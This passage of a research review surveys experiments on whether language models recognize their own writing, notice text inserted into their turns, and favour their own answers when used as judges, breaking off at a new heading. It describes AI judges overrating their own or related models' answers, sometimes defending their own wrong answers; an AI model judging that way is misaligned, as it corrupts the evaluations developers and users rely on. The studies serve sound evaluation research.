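A model can predict its own text with unusual confidence and still be unable to identify that text as its own. Researchers therefore also test self-recognition by asking models directly about authorship. Published results range from reliable recognition to complete failure, and differences in how researchers ask the question explain much of the disagreement.

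### Ways of asking and their chance levels

Some researchers show a model two texts and ask which one it wrote. Others show it a single text and ask whether it is the author, or have it choose the author from a list. A different kind of question is whether the model wrote its last turn in the current conversation or someone else inserted it.

The same ability to recognize one's own text can produce very different test scores depending on the question. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) makes these scores comparable by assuming that the model rates each text for how much it looks like its own, then picks the text with the highest rating. It also assumes that ratings of other authors' texts come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the rating of the model's own text comes from one with mean X. X therefore measures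 the model's ability.

With two texts, the model is right with probability Φ(X/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under the same assumption, a model that sees a single text and says "yes" whenever the score is above X/2 is right with probability Φ(X/2).

| Question | No ability (X = 0) | Weak ability (X = 0.36) | Moderate ability (X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two texts is yours? | 50% | 60% | 76% |
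| Is this text yours? | 50% | 57% | 69% |
| Which of these ten texts is yours? | 10% | 17% | 34% |

A model's bias toward texts in a certain position also affects its score. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Opus tended to choose the last text and Llama 3 8B the first, and longer answers strengthened both tendencies. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from raising the score, but the bias can still hide a model's ability to recognize its own text, because a model that always picks the first text scores 50% even if it can tell which one it wrote.

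When a model is asked whether it wrote a single text, it may be biased towards answering "yes" or "no". If it wrote one text in ten, it can score 90% by always answering "no". Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on the model's own texts and the accuracy on other authors' texts, is 50% for a model that always gives the same answer.

### Ten models that mostly answered "no"

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Know Thyself?* that ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, consistently failed to recognize their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, among them stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length.

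| Measure | 100 words | 500 words | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on "Did you write this?" | 82.1% | 72.3% | 90% for always answering "no" |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 47.9% and 90.0% | 11.4% and 90.0% | 90% for always answering "no" |
| Share of texts attributed to GPT or Claude models, choosing from ten names | 94.0% | 97.7% | These models wrote 40% |

When choosing from ten names, the models were right 10.3% of the time at one length and 10.9% at the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. The paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which length. Only four or five of the ten models ever chose their own name.

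The yes/no results are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because 90% accuracy is the wrong standard for recognition. A model that always answers "no" would score 90% without recognizing anything, while a model with the moderate ability in the first table and no bias towards either answer would score 69%. A bias towards "yes" can also lower accuracy. One model scored 11.4%, which is possible only if it answered "yes" to at least 87% of the texts it hadn't written. That model must be Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one that mostly answered "yes" to the longer texts.

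Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of its own texts that it identifies. All the scores were below 0.30. Always answering "yes" would give 0.18, and the weak and moderate abilities in the first table would give about 0.21 and 0.31. The scores are therefore consistent with either a weak ability or none. They are also limited evidence about models that rarely answer "yes". In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty wasn't a good idea, which concerns when to answer "yes" and doesn't show how well the model could recognize its own text.

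A model must be able to identify its own name to choose itself from a list. GPT-5 rejected "gpt-5" as a fake option on the grounds that no such model had been released. GLM-4.5 answered "Claude" half the time when asked who it was. The models' written reasoning also linked good writing with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini, which helps explain why they named GPT and Claude so often. Telling the models in advance which ten systems had written the texts hardly improved any of these results.

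### Choosing the better text

Davidson and colleagues based their test on security questions. They asked ten models to write questions whose answers would let them recognise themselves, collected answers from all ten, and had each model pick its own answer from two, three or five options. They removed answers that named a model or developer. Each model made more than 45,000 choices.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that models asked to identify their own answer pick the one they consider best, whoever wrote it. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. Weaker models consistently picked the answers of stronger ones, and the pattern stayed the same when the researchers asked which answer the models preferred. Accuracy exceeded 90% on some questions, often because a model had refused to answer or used unusual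 formatting.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic comparison so far, tested whether 21 models could recognise their own writing in summaries, conversation, answers to safety questions and code. It compared the strength of the judging model and the other text's author using ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. When the pair of texts appeared in a user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the judge's rating exceeded the other model's. Accuracy fell below 50% when the other model was much stronger.

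This gap in strength explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in each model's accuracy. To remove its effect, the researchers estimated each model's accuracy against an equally rated author. For single texts, they used balanced accuracy.

| Where the texts stand | Choosing between two texts | Judging one text |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message (23 configurations) | 59.9% | 54.0% |
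| In the assistant's turn (12 configurations) | 59.8% | 51.6% |

Models should score somewhat lower with one text than with two, which explains part of the difference between the columns. By Davidson and colleagues' formula, a model that scores 60% with two texts should score about 57% with one. The rest of the difference may arise because models favour one answer, or because comparing two texts helps them more than the formula predicts. Some models did much better than average. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 79% on pairs in the assistant's turn, but only 54% on single texts there.

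These estimates suggest that many models have a modest ability to recognize their own text, beyond choosing the better text. However, two models with equal ratings may still differ in quality on a particular task, and St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length or correctness. When they compared only models with nearly equal ratings, few texts remained and many of the pairs came from the same developer, so their estimates for equally rated models depend on a straight line fitted mostly to pairs with unequal ratings.

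### Length and human writing

Earlier positive results often came from comparisons with human text. Laine and colleagues included such a test in their 2024 Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures what models know about themselves and their circumstances. According to Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, the model continues the opening of a human text and later has to tell its continuation from the original. Several larger models succeeded, but Llama-2-7b-chat did not. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng also reported that GPT-4 could tell its summaries from human ones.

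Ackerman and Panickssery used these tasks to examine Llama3-8B-Instruct more closely. When the model chose between two texts, it recognised its own against human text in all four datasets and against other models' text in three. They found that its texts were usually longer and that it used length as a clue. After they cut all texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its own writing from human writing, but it lost most or all of its ability to distinguish it from other chat models' writing.

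A model could pass a test of telling its own text from human text by choosing whatever sounds like an AI assistant. The result after trimming fits this explanation, since chat models write in similar ways. Still, length can be a legitimate clue if a model has learned that its own answers are usually long.

The researchers also showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written that text. They counted the model as correct if it gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human text, so a general tendency to answer "yes" could not affect the score.

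| Source of the texts | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Llama3-8B base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC news | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia tasks | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did better than chance in every dataset except the Wikipedia tasks. The base model, judging its own output, failed in every dataset. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned about its own writing during post-training. The comparison isn't quite even, because a base model learns to imitate human text, so its output should be harder to distinguish from human text.

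### A direction for claimed authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for a signal inside the model that drives its answers. They took 290 pairs of texts in which the model had correctly judged both the human text and its own, and averaged the difference between its internal states just before the two answers. They removed components associated with answer letters, "yes" and "no", and pronouns. This left a vector, a direction along which they could push the model's state.

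Pushing in one direction at layers 14 to 16 made the model claim it had written every test text, including those by humans, and pushing in the other direction made it deny writing any of them, including its own. The effect extended beyond multiple-choice answers. When asked who had written a news article about lawsuits over voting, the model normally guessed a journalist, but after the push it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Applying the vector only to the texts as the model read them, and not to its answer, also changed its judgements.

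The vector controls whether the model claims authorship, but this doesn't show that the model bases its claims on knowledge of its own style. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technically complex. A model could therefore claim a text because it resembles what an assistant ought to write. To check whether the vector simply made the model agree, the researchers applied it to an unrelated question about recognising names. At layer 16, pushing towards self-authorship had no effect on the answers, while pushing strongly away from it had a modest effect.

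St. Amand and colleagues showed that a model can also learn to claim another model's style as its own. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own, using at most a few hundred examples. On formats it hadn't trained on, its accuracy at this task rose by 23 percentage points when the texts were in the user's message. Training it to recognise its own text changed its accuracy by +2 and −5 points in the same formats. The starting accuracies differ, so these results don't show that another model's text is easier to learn.

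### Information that the answers do not use

A model that assigns high probability to its own text could recognise the text from that alone. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, Llama3-8B-Instruct had much lower perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) on its own text than on human text. But the correlation between perplexity and the model's answers about which text it wrote was at most 0.16 and often had the wrong sign. In most cases, the model would have done better by choosing the text with the lower perplexity.

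Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, measured how much information is available for telling a model's summaries from human ones. They had four models summarise BBC articles in one or two sentences, then gave the models these summaries and the BBC's own. They trained a simple classifier to separate the two kinds using the model's average internal state at one layer. They compared the classifier with perplexity using AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random summary by the model as more likely to be the model's own than a random human one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

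| Model | Classifier, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Classifier, summary only | Perplexity, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100% | 99.7% | 99.99% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.99% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.96% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

Perplexity identifies the model's summaries almost perfectly when the prompt is present, but it is useless or misleading without the prompt because it also reflects how predictable the topic is. Ministral assigned lower perplexity to the human summaries than to its own, perhaps because the human ones were in its training data. The classifier works in both conditions, so the internal states must contain information about the source that perplexity doesn't capture.

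That information may only distinguish a BBC editor's writing from AI text in general. Ardoin and colleagues didn't include summaries by other models in this test, so a classifier that had learned to detect any AI text would do equally well. The researchers also told the classifier who wrote each text, so the models never had to report which ones were theirs.

### Noticing inserted text

A model has more evidence when the question is about the current conversation, because it can compare its last turn with the prompt and with what it would have said. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using harmless choices such as indie or blockbuster games. They kept questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted text that argued for the other option. The inserted text was a piece of reasoning, the start of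 an answer or a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether anyone had inserted part of its output.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the type, and never misidentified its untouched replies as insertions, for a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%. Its answers were very sensitive to the wording of the question. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning.

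Models also often returned to their usual preference without saying that anything was wrong. Wang and colleagues call this resistance, and it was almost uncorrelated with detection across models (r = 0.08). Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models detect it much more often but hardly changed resistance, which depended mainly on whether the inserted text contradicted the model's usual choice. A faithful predictor that had learned Opus's preference for indie games would also predict a return to them, so resistance alone is poor evidence that a model recognises foreign text.

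In longer records of software work, the models' answers depended on other clues. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to label an attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled nearly everything as not its own, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the tags changed its answers.

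Wang and colleagues therefore also used fixed conversations from public datasets and replaced one assistant turn in some of them. Opus 4.6 did best of 14 models at telling original turns from replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. This test removes differences in tasks and software, but the models hadn't written the original turns either. A model could succeed by noticing that a turn didn't fit the rest of the conversation. When asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

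### Comparing a word with an earlier intention

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested what such answers depend on by changing a model's internal states while leaving the conversation the same. He showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as their reply. When he asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually said it was an accident.

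Lindsey then repeated the experiment while adding the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's states on the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Neither adding the pattern for a random other word nor adding the "bread" pattern after the inserted reply had this effect. The results cover 50 combinations of sentence and word. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, but many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

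If Opus judged the inserted word only by rereading the text, it would have given the same answer with and without the added pattern. The experiment is good evidence that Opus uses internal states from before the word appeared. It doesn't establish that these states are intentions, because activating "bread" on the sentence may make the word seem to fit the context better, and the model may accept it for that reason.

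G. and Lindsey ran a related experiment on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using their pairs of open and specific prompts. They told the model to answer a prompt and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. A model stores internal states for each token and uses them to process later ones. The researchers replaced the stored states for one prompt with those for the other prompt in its pair.

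In one version, the model freely chose a food to write about, and the researchers replaced the stored states for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". The model then wrongly reported a prefill. The researchers could produce this error in all eight subject areas. In the reverse version, they inserted "Haggis is" after "Think of a food", and the model correctly reported a prefill. Replacing the stored states with those for "Describe haggis" suppressed the report. They tested this version in the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection. The replacement lowered the probability of reporting a prefill from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

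The replacement worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention only when it has to report. They also split the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part along the directions that encode surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. Llama's explicit reports therefore use a different mechanism from the one through which surprise changes its confidence. This would explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found perplexity and stated authorship so weakly related.

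The evidence for a separate mechanism is stronger than the evidence for a stored intention. The states for "Describe haggis" contain the user's request as well as any plan to write about haggis. After the replacement, a freely written answer about pizza no longer fits the request, and a reader who knew nothing of the model's plans would also find it suspicious. Lindsey's experiment better avoids this problem because the added pattern doesn't come from a different request.

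### What recognition adds to a change in prediction

Lower entropy on a model's own text shows that something about the text affects its next-token predictions. If the model can also correctly say whether it wrote the text, it can report information about the source and could use that information in deciding what to do. For example, it might give less weight to a fact it had only guessed, or refuse to continue a harmful reply that someone else had inserted. Either result can occur without the other. Llama3-8B-Instruct showed a clear difference in perplexity, but its answers about authorship hardly reflected it, and a model can answer correctly from a formatting tag without any difference in entropy.

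Correctly identifying its own text doesn't show that a model has special access to what it wrote, because an outside predictor familiar with its style could do the same. As with entropy, the fair comparison is with another model trained on many of the first model's texts. Here, the texts to be told apart also need to be matched for length and quality.

Even perfect access to its earlier states wouldn't tell a model whether a word was inserted. The model can detect only whether the word matches what it would probably have written. This usually coincides with authorship, because models seldom produce very unlikely words. But if Opus happened to sample "bread" after an unrelated sentence, it would deny writing the word as often as if the word had been inserted. It would likewise accept as its own an inserted word that it had been likely to produce.

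## Whether models rate their own text above equal text by others

Developers often use a language model as a judge to score or compare answers in place of a human rater. The judge may favour answers it wrote itself. Self-preference means rating one's own text above text by others that independent judges find equally good. A judge that wrote the best answer and picks it isn't biased, so researchers have to separate bias from real differences in quality.

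### Recognition and preference in news summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, which also contain human summaries. In the pairwise test, they showed a model an article and two summaries, one of them its own, and asked either which it preferred or which it had written. The model's score is the average probability it gave to its own summary across both orders, so 0.5 means no preference or no recognition. In the individual test, they showed the model one summary at a time and asked either for a rating from one to five or whether the model had written it.

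When shown pairs of summaries, GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. Its preference score for its own summaries, where 0.5 means no preference, was 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/Daily Mail. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 and 0.43, so on the second dataset it slightly preferred summaries by people and other models. Llama scored 0.51 on both, but it reversed 89% of its choices when the order of the summaries changed, so little besides order could have influenced them. Recognition was weaker when the models judged summaries one at a time, and only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to any useful degree.

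Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama's 63% of the time, a smaller advantage than GPT-4 gave its own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues also note that when two models judge each other's summaries, their preference scores for their own can add up to more than 1. In some pairs, each model prefers its own summary, and they can't both be better. This argument assumes a single standard of quality, but two people with different tastes can each prefer their own essay without caring who wrote it.

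To test whether recognizing their own text makes models prefer it, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama to pick out their own summaries, using up to 500 articles. As controls, they trained other copies of the models to make unrelated choices, such as picking the longer summary. The table gives GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/Daily Mail after training on that dataset.

| What GPT-3.5 learned to do | Recognition score | Preference score |
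|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Self-recognition and self-preference are correlated, and training on one dataset also raised both scores on the other. Panickssery and colleagues take this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference. They also checked that training hadn't simply improved the summaries. After they excluded runs that made the writing worse, the average preference for the trained models' summaries over the originals was 0.46.

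The control rows suggest a simpler explanation. A model trained to pick the longer summary may keep picking it whatever the question is, since the prompts are nearly identical and the answer is always "1" or "2". Both scores would then measure how often its own summary is the longer one. Training on recognition could carry over to the preference question in the same way. Asking the recognition-trained model which summary has more vowels would test this. The paper's summary of its results also puts both models above 90% accuracy after training, but its table gives Llama recognition scores of only 0.45 on XSUM and 0.59 on CNN/Daily Mail after training on 500 examples from the same dataset.

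In a final experiment, the researchers labelled each summary with its source, either correctly or with the labels swapped. On XSUM, swapping the labels reduced GPT-4's preference for its own summary from 0.73 to 0.32 and GPT-3.5's from 0.61 to 0.46, so both favoured the other summary, which was labelled as theirs. On CNN/Daily Mail, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. The swap did not affect Llama's preference on either dataset.

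### A preference for familiar text

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it if it favours any text that it finds easy to predict. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers. They measured bias as how much more often a judge agreed with people when people preferred the judge's own answer than when they preferred the other one. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, a bias of 0.52, which was the largest of the eight models. Three models had slightly negative values.

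This measure doesn't fully separate bias from quality. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and any developer's model would get the maximum value of 1 if, as judge, it always chose GPT-4's answer. Showing that the bias concerns GPT-4's own text would require other judges' verdicts on the same pairs.

Wataoka and colleagues then compared six open models' verdicts with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Four of the six were also about as likely to choose their own answer as another model's answer with the same advantage in perplexity. For these four, familiarity could explain the whole preference for their own answers. The researchers couldn't include GPT-4 because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

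Familiarity could predict a model's verdicts without causing them. Post-training teaches a model to write the kind of answer its developer considers good, which makes the model assign such answers higher probability and, presumably, higher ratings. A model could therefore rate answers by the standards it learned in post-training and still favor text with lower perplexity.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

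On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can tell whether a model was right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers to mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with those of seven other models. More accurate models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually justified. On mathematics questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own.

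However, when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the same model chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and votes for itself on 94 of those, and on four of the five it got wrong. Then 94 of its 98 votes for itself go to correct answers, although it voted for itself on 80% of the questions it got wrong.

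A judge may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it makes the same mistake again while judging. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the difficulty of the question explains the judge's error, it should vote for either answer at about the same rate. They reran four earlier studies, including *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which covers open-ended tasks, and those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues.

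| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over its vote for another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

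On average, 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments did not exceed the judge's preference for other models' inferior answers. (The abstract words this figure differently, but the introduction and conclusion agree on it.) Some larger models' self-preference was still substantially above that baseline, though the figure for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics rests on only 20 questions. The results were similar but noisier when the researchers used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

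The negative values for GPT-4 weaken the founding study considerably. When GPT-4's summary was the worse of the two, GPT-4 was less likely to choose it than to choose another model's inferior summary put in its place. But the comparison covers only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were inferior. The replacements may also have been better than GPT-4's own summaries, since two summaries can both lose to a third by very different margins.

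The two teams also disagree about whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges defended fewer of their mistakes when they reasoned at length before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues, using the new baseline, found that reasoning had no consistent benefit and made some Qwen models favour themselves more.

### Human ratings and related models

Open-ended answers have no key to check against, so Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers, which three trained annotators also rated. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation for each judge:

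judge's score = δ + β · human score + γ · (own answer) + λ · (answer by a related model)

Here δ is the judge's general leniency, β is how closely it follows the human ratings, γ is the bonus it gives its own answers, and λ is the bonus it gives other models from the same developer. γ was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. The bonuses were small, around 0.02, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size.

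Noise in the human ratings could produce part of this pattern. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was low after correction for chance (0.28, where 1 is perfect). Random error in a rating makes the estimated β too small, so the equation only partly adjusts for real differences in quality. A strong judge would then appear to overrate its own answers and a weak judge to underrate them, as with GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable ratings can inflate their estimates. Their main results held when they controlled for length and when they replaced the human ratings with those of unrelated models.

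The GPT and Claude judges also favored text from related models, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates this family preference by never having a judge score its own output. Related models share training data and methods, so similar standards for a good answer would explain the preference. Self-recognition could explain it only if judges misidentify related models' text as their own.

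### Newer judges

The strongest recent evidence for self-preference comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did, and all eight favoured their own answers. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

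Every judge ranks the same answers, so writing well does not raise a model's measured self-preference. But the judges may still favour different qualities. If one developer trains its model to value caution and another trains its model to value completeness, each model will write and judge by its own standard. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. If judges favoured their own answers mainly because they knew who wrote them, revealing the names would probably have increased self-preference, unless the judges had already recognised their answers or were correcting for bias.

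Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, 30 times, and then rated unlabeled selections, including their own. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The average advantage was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for each judge's severity and each model's skill at selecting. That figure excludes two judges whose ratings barely varied (at least 81% of them fell on two adjacent scores).

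The near-zero average may hide opposite tendencies, since the effect varied widely between judges in a version of the analysis that included all ten. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity can't be a major cause of self-preference, because a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But they didn't measure perplexity, and a shuffled list of ready-made sentences may be about equally predictable regardless of which model chose them. Their result fits a preference for the judge's own wording, which was present only in the medical answers, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

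Some evidence still suggests that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges mark answers against lists of yes/no criteria, and asked nine of them whether they had written each answer. They measured undeserved credit with a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours its own output. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. But Davidson and colleagues had found that models tend to identify the answers they consider best as their own. The preference could therefore cause the recognition, because a judge that overrates one of its answers might be more likely to identify it as its own.

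Much of the self-preference in early studies reflects the quality of the answers or the judge's own mistakes. Some strong judges still favour their own written answers after corrections for both. A learned taste for that kind of writing explains this at least as well as the judge recognising its own text. To separate the two explanations, one could train a different model to share the judge's standards and see whether it favours the judge's answers just as much.

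### Different texts under the same framing

A blind judge compares two different texts without being told who wrote either. Its preference can come from any difference between them, including length, tone and correctness. The experiment never varies what the judge is told about who wrote them, so even a perfect measurement of self-preference would not show whether the judge would rate the same text differently if it were presented as someone else's.

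A model that prefers its own summary of an article to one by Qwen may be responding to the text or to the author label. Swapping the labels shows which, because a model responding to the text will still choose its own summary when it is labeled as Qwen's. In the swapped-label experiment, GPT-4's choices mostly followed the label on XSUM and mostly followed the text on CNN/Daily Mail.

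## Judging the same text under different stated authors

A cleaner test of a label keeps the text identical and changes only the stated author. The label's wording matters a lot. "An AI wrote this" refers to a class of authors, and "Gemini wrote this" refers to a specific one with a reputation, but neither tells a model that the text is its own, as "you wrote this" does. Most experiments have used labels for a class or a named model.

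### Literary exercises by a person and by an AI

In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 exercises from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same 30 styles. Judges saw both versions of an exercise and chose the one that better matched the style. Some judges saw no authors' names, some saw correct labels ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and some saw the labels swapped.

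The judges were 556 people, each assigned to one condition, and 13 models. In a second study, 14 models compared Queneau's exercises with versions that all 14 had written.

| Judges and AI versions | AI version chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Shift from correct to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, GPT-4's versions | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, GPT-4's versions | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
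| 14 models, versions by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

All 13 models in the first study favoured the text with the human label, and did so more strongly than people did. The models' shift was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" as with the original labels, which contrasted a celebrated author with a chatbot. It was also about as large when "written by an award-winning AI" was compared with "written by a human", so prestige probably doesn't explain the effect. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently the oldest, had the largest shift.

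### Whether the models copy human verdicts

A faithful predictor's verdicts should also shift with the stated author, because it is predicting what a judge would write, and human judges respond to labels. Haverals and Martin cite experiments in which people rated identical articles as less competent and trustworthy, and identical music as less moving, when they believed a machine had made them. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) suggests that raters might mark down writing that involved AI because they give the AI part of the credit or expect more of a writer who had its help. A model that has learned how people talk about AI writing should therefore favour the text with the human label, even if it has no view of itself as an AI.

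Haverals and Martin similarly suggest that models have learned the prejudice from training text, where mentions of AI writing are often critical, and that post-training on human preferences teaches models to defer to people.

The size of the shift is harder to explain. A model that matched how often these 556 people chose each text would shift by 13.7 points, but the models shifted by 34.3. However, a model that always gives the choice it considers most likely will exaggerate a human tendency. People chose Queneau's text 52.2% of the time under correct labels and GPT-4's text 61.5% of the time under swapped labels. A model that always gave the majority's choice would shift by 100 points while predicting the majority correctly both times.

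Much milder sharpening would be enough here. Swapping the labels multiplied the odds of choosing the AI version by 1.75 for people and by 4.21 for models. Sampling at a temperature of 0.4 raises odds to the power 2.5, which would turn the human factor of 1.75 into about 4.1. This is a rough calculation on averages over 30 styles, but it shows that models could copy human verdicts and still shift more than people do. The people in the experiment may also judge AI writing less harshly than the people who wrote the models' training text.

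Results for individual styles fit the copying explanation less well. The models shifted most on the exercises called "Cockney" and "Abusive", by 67 points each. People shifted most on "Tactile", by 33 points, and by only 11.6 points on "Cockney". With about 31 human answers per style and condition, the ranking of styles for people is noisy, but sharpening alone shouldn't change which styles show the largest effects.

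Swapping the author labels moved models' and people's choices in opposite directions for the lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". The translation of Queneau's exercise contains no "e", while GPT-4's version contains nine. Models chose the faulty version 28.9% of the time under correct labels and 63.9% under swapped ones, while people chose it 38.7% and 18.2% of the time. The fall among people could be chance, but they showed no sign of the models' large rise. Models process tokens rather than letters, so they may have missed the errors and relied on the label. GPT-4o Mini's response described the faulty version as "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". A judge that can't check the text has more reason to use the label as evidence of quality, whether or not it is copying anyone.

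The models' stated reasons changed along with their choices. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which a model discussed the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with swapped labels. The model's choice changed in 32.5% of the pairs. When both explanations appealed to the rules of the style, the model switched which text the argument supported 30.1% of the time, compared with 9.0% for arguments about clarity. Nearly all of these reversals favoured the text labelled as human. Because the models wrote their reasons after choosing, the explanations don't show what caused the shift.

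### Rating one text at a time

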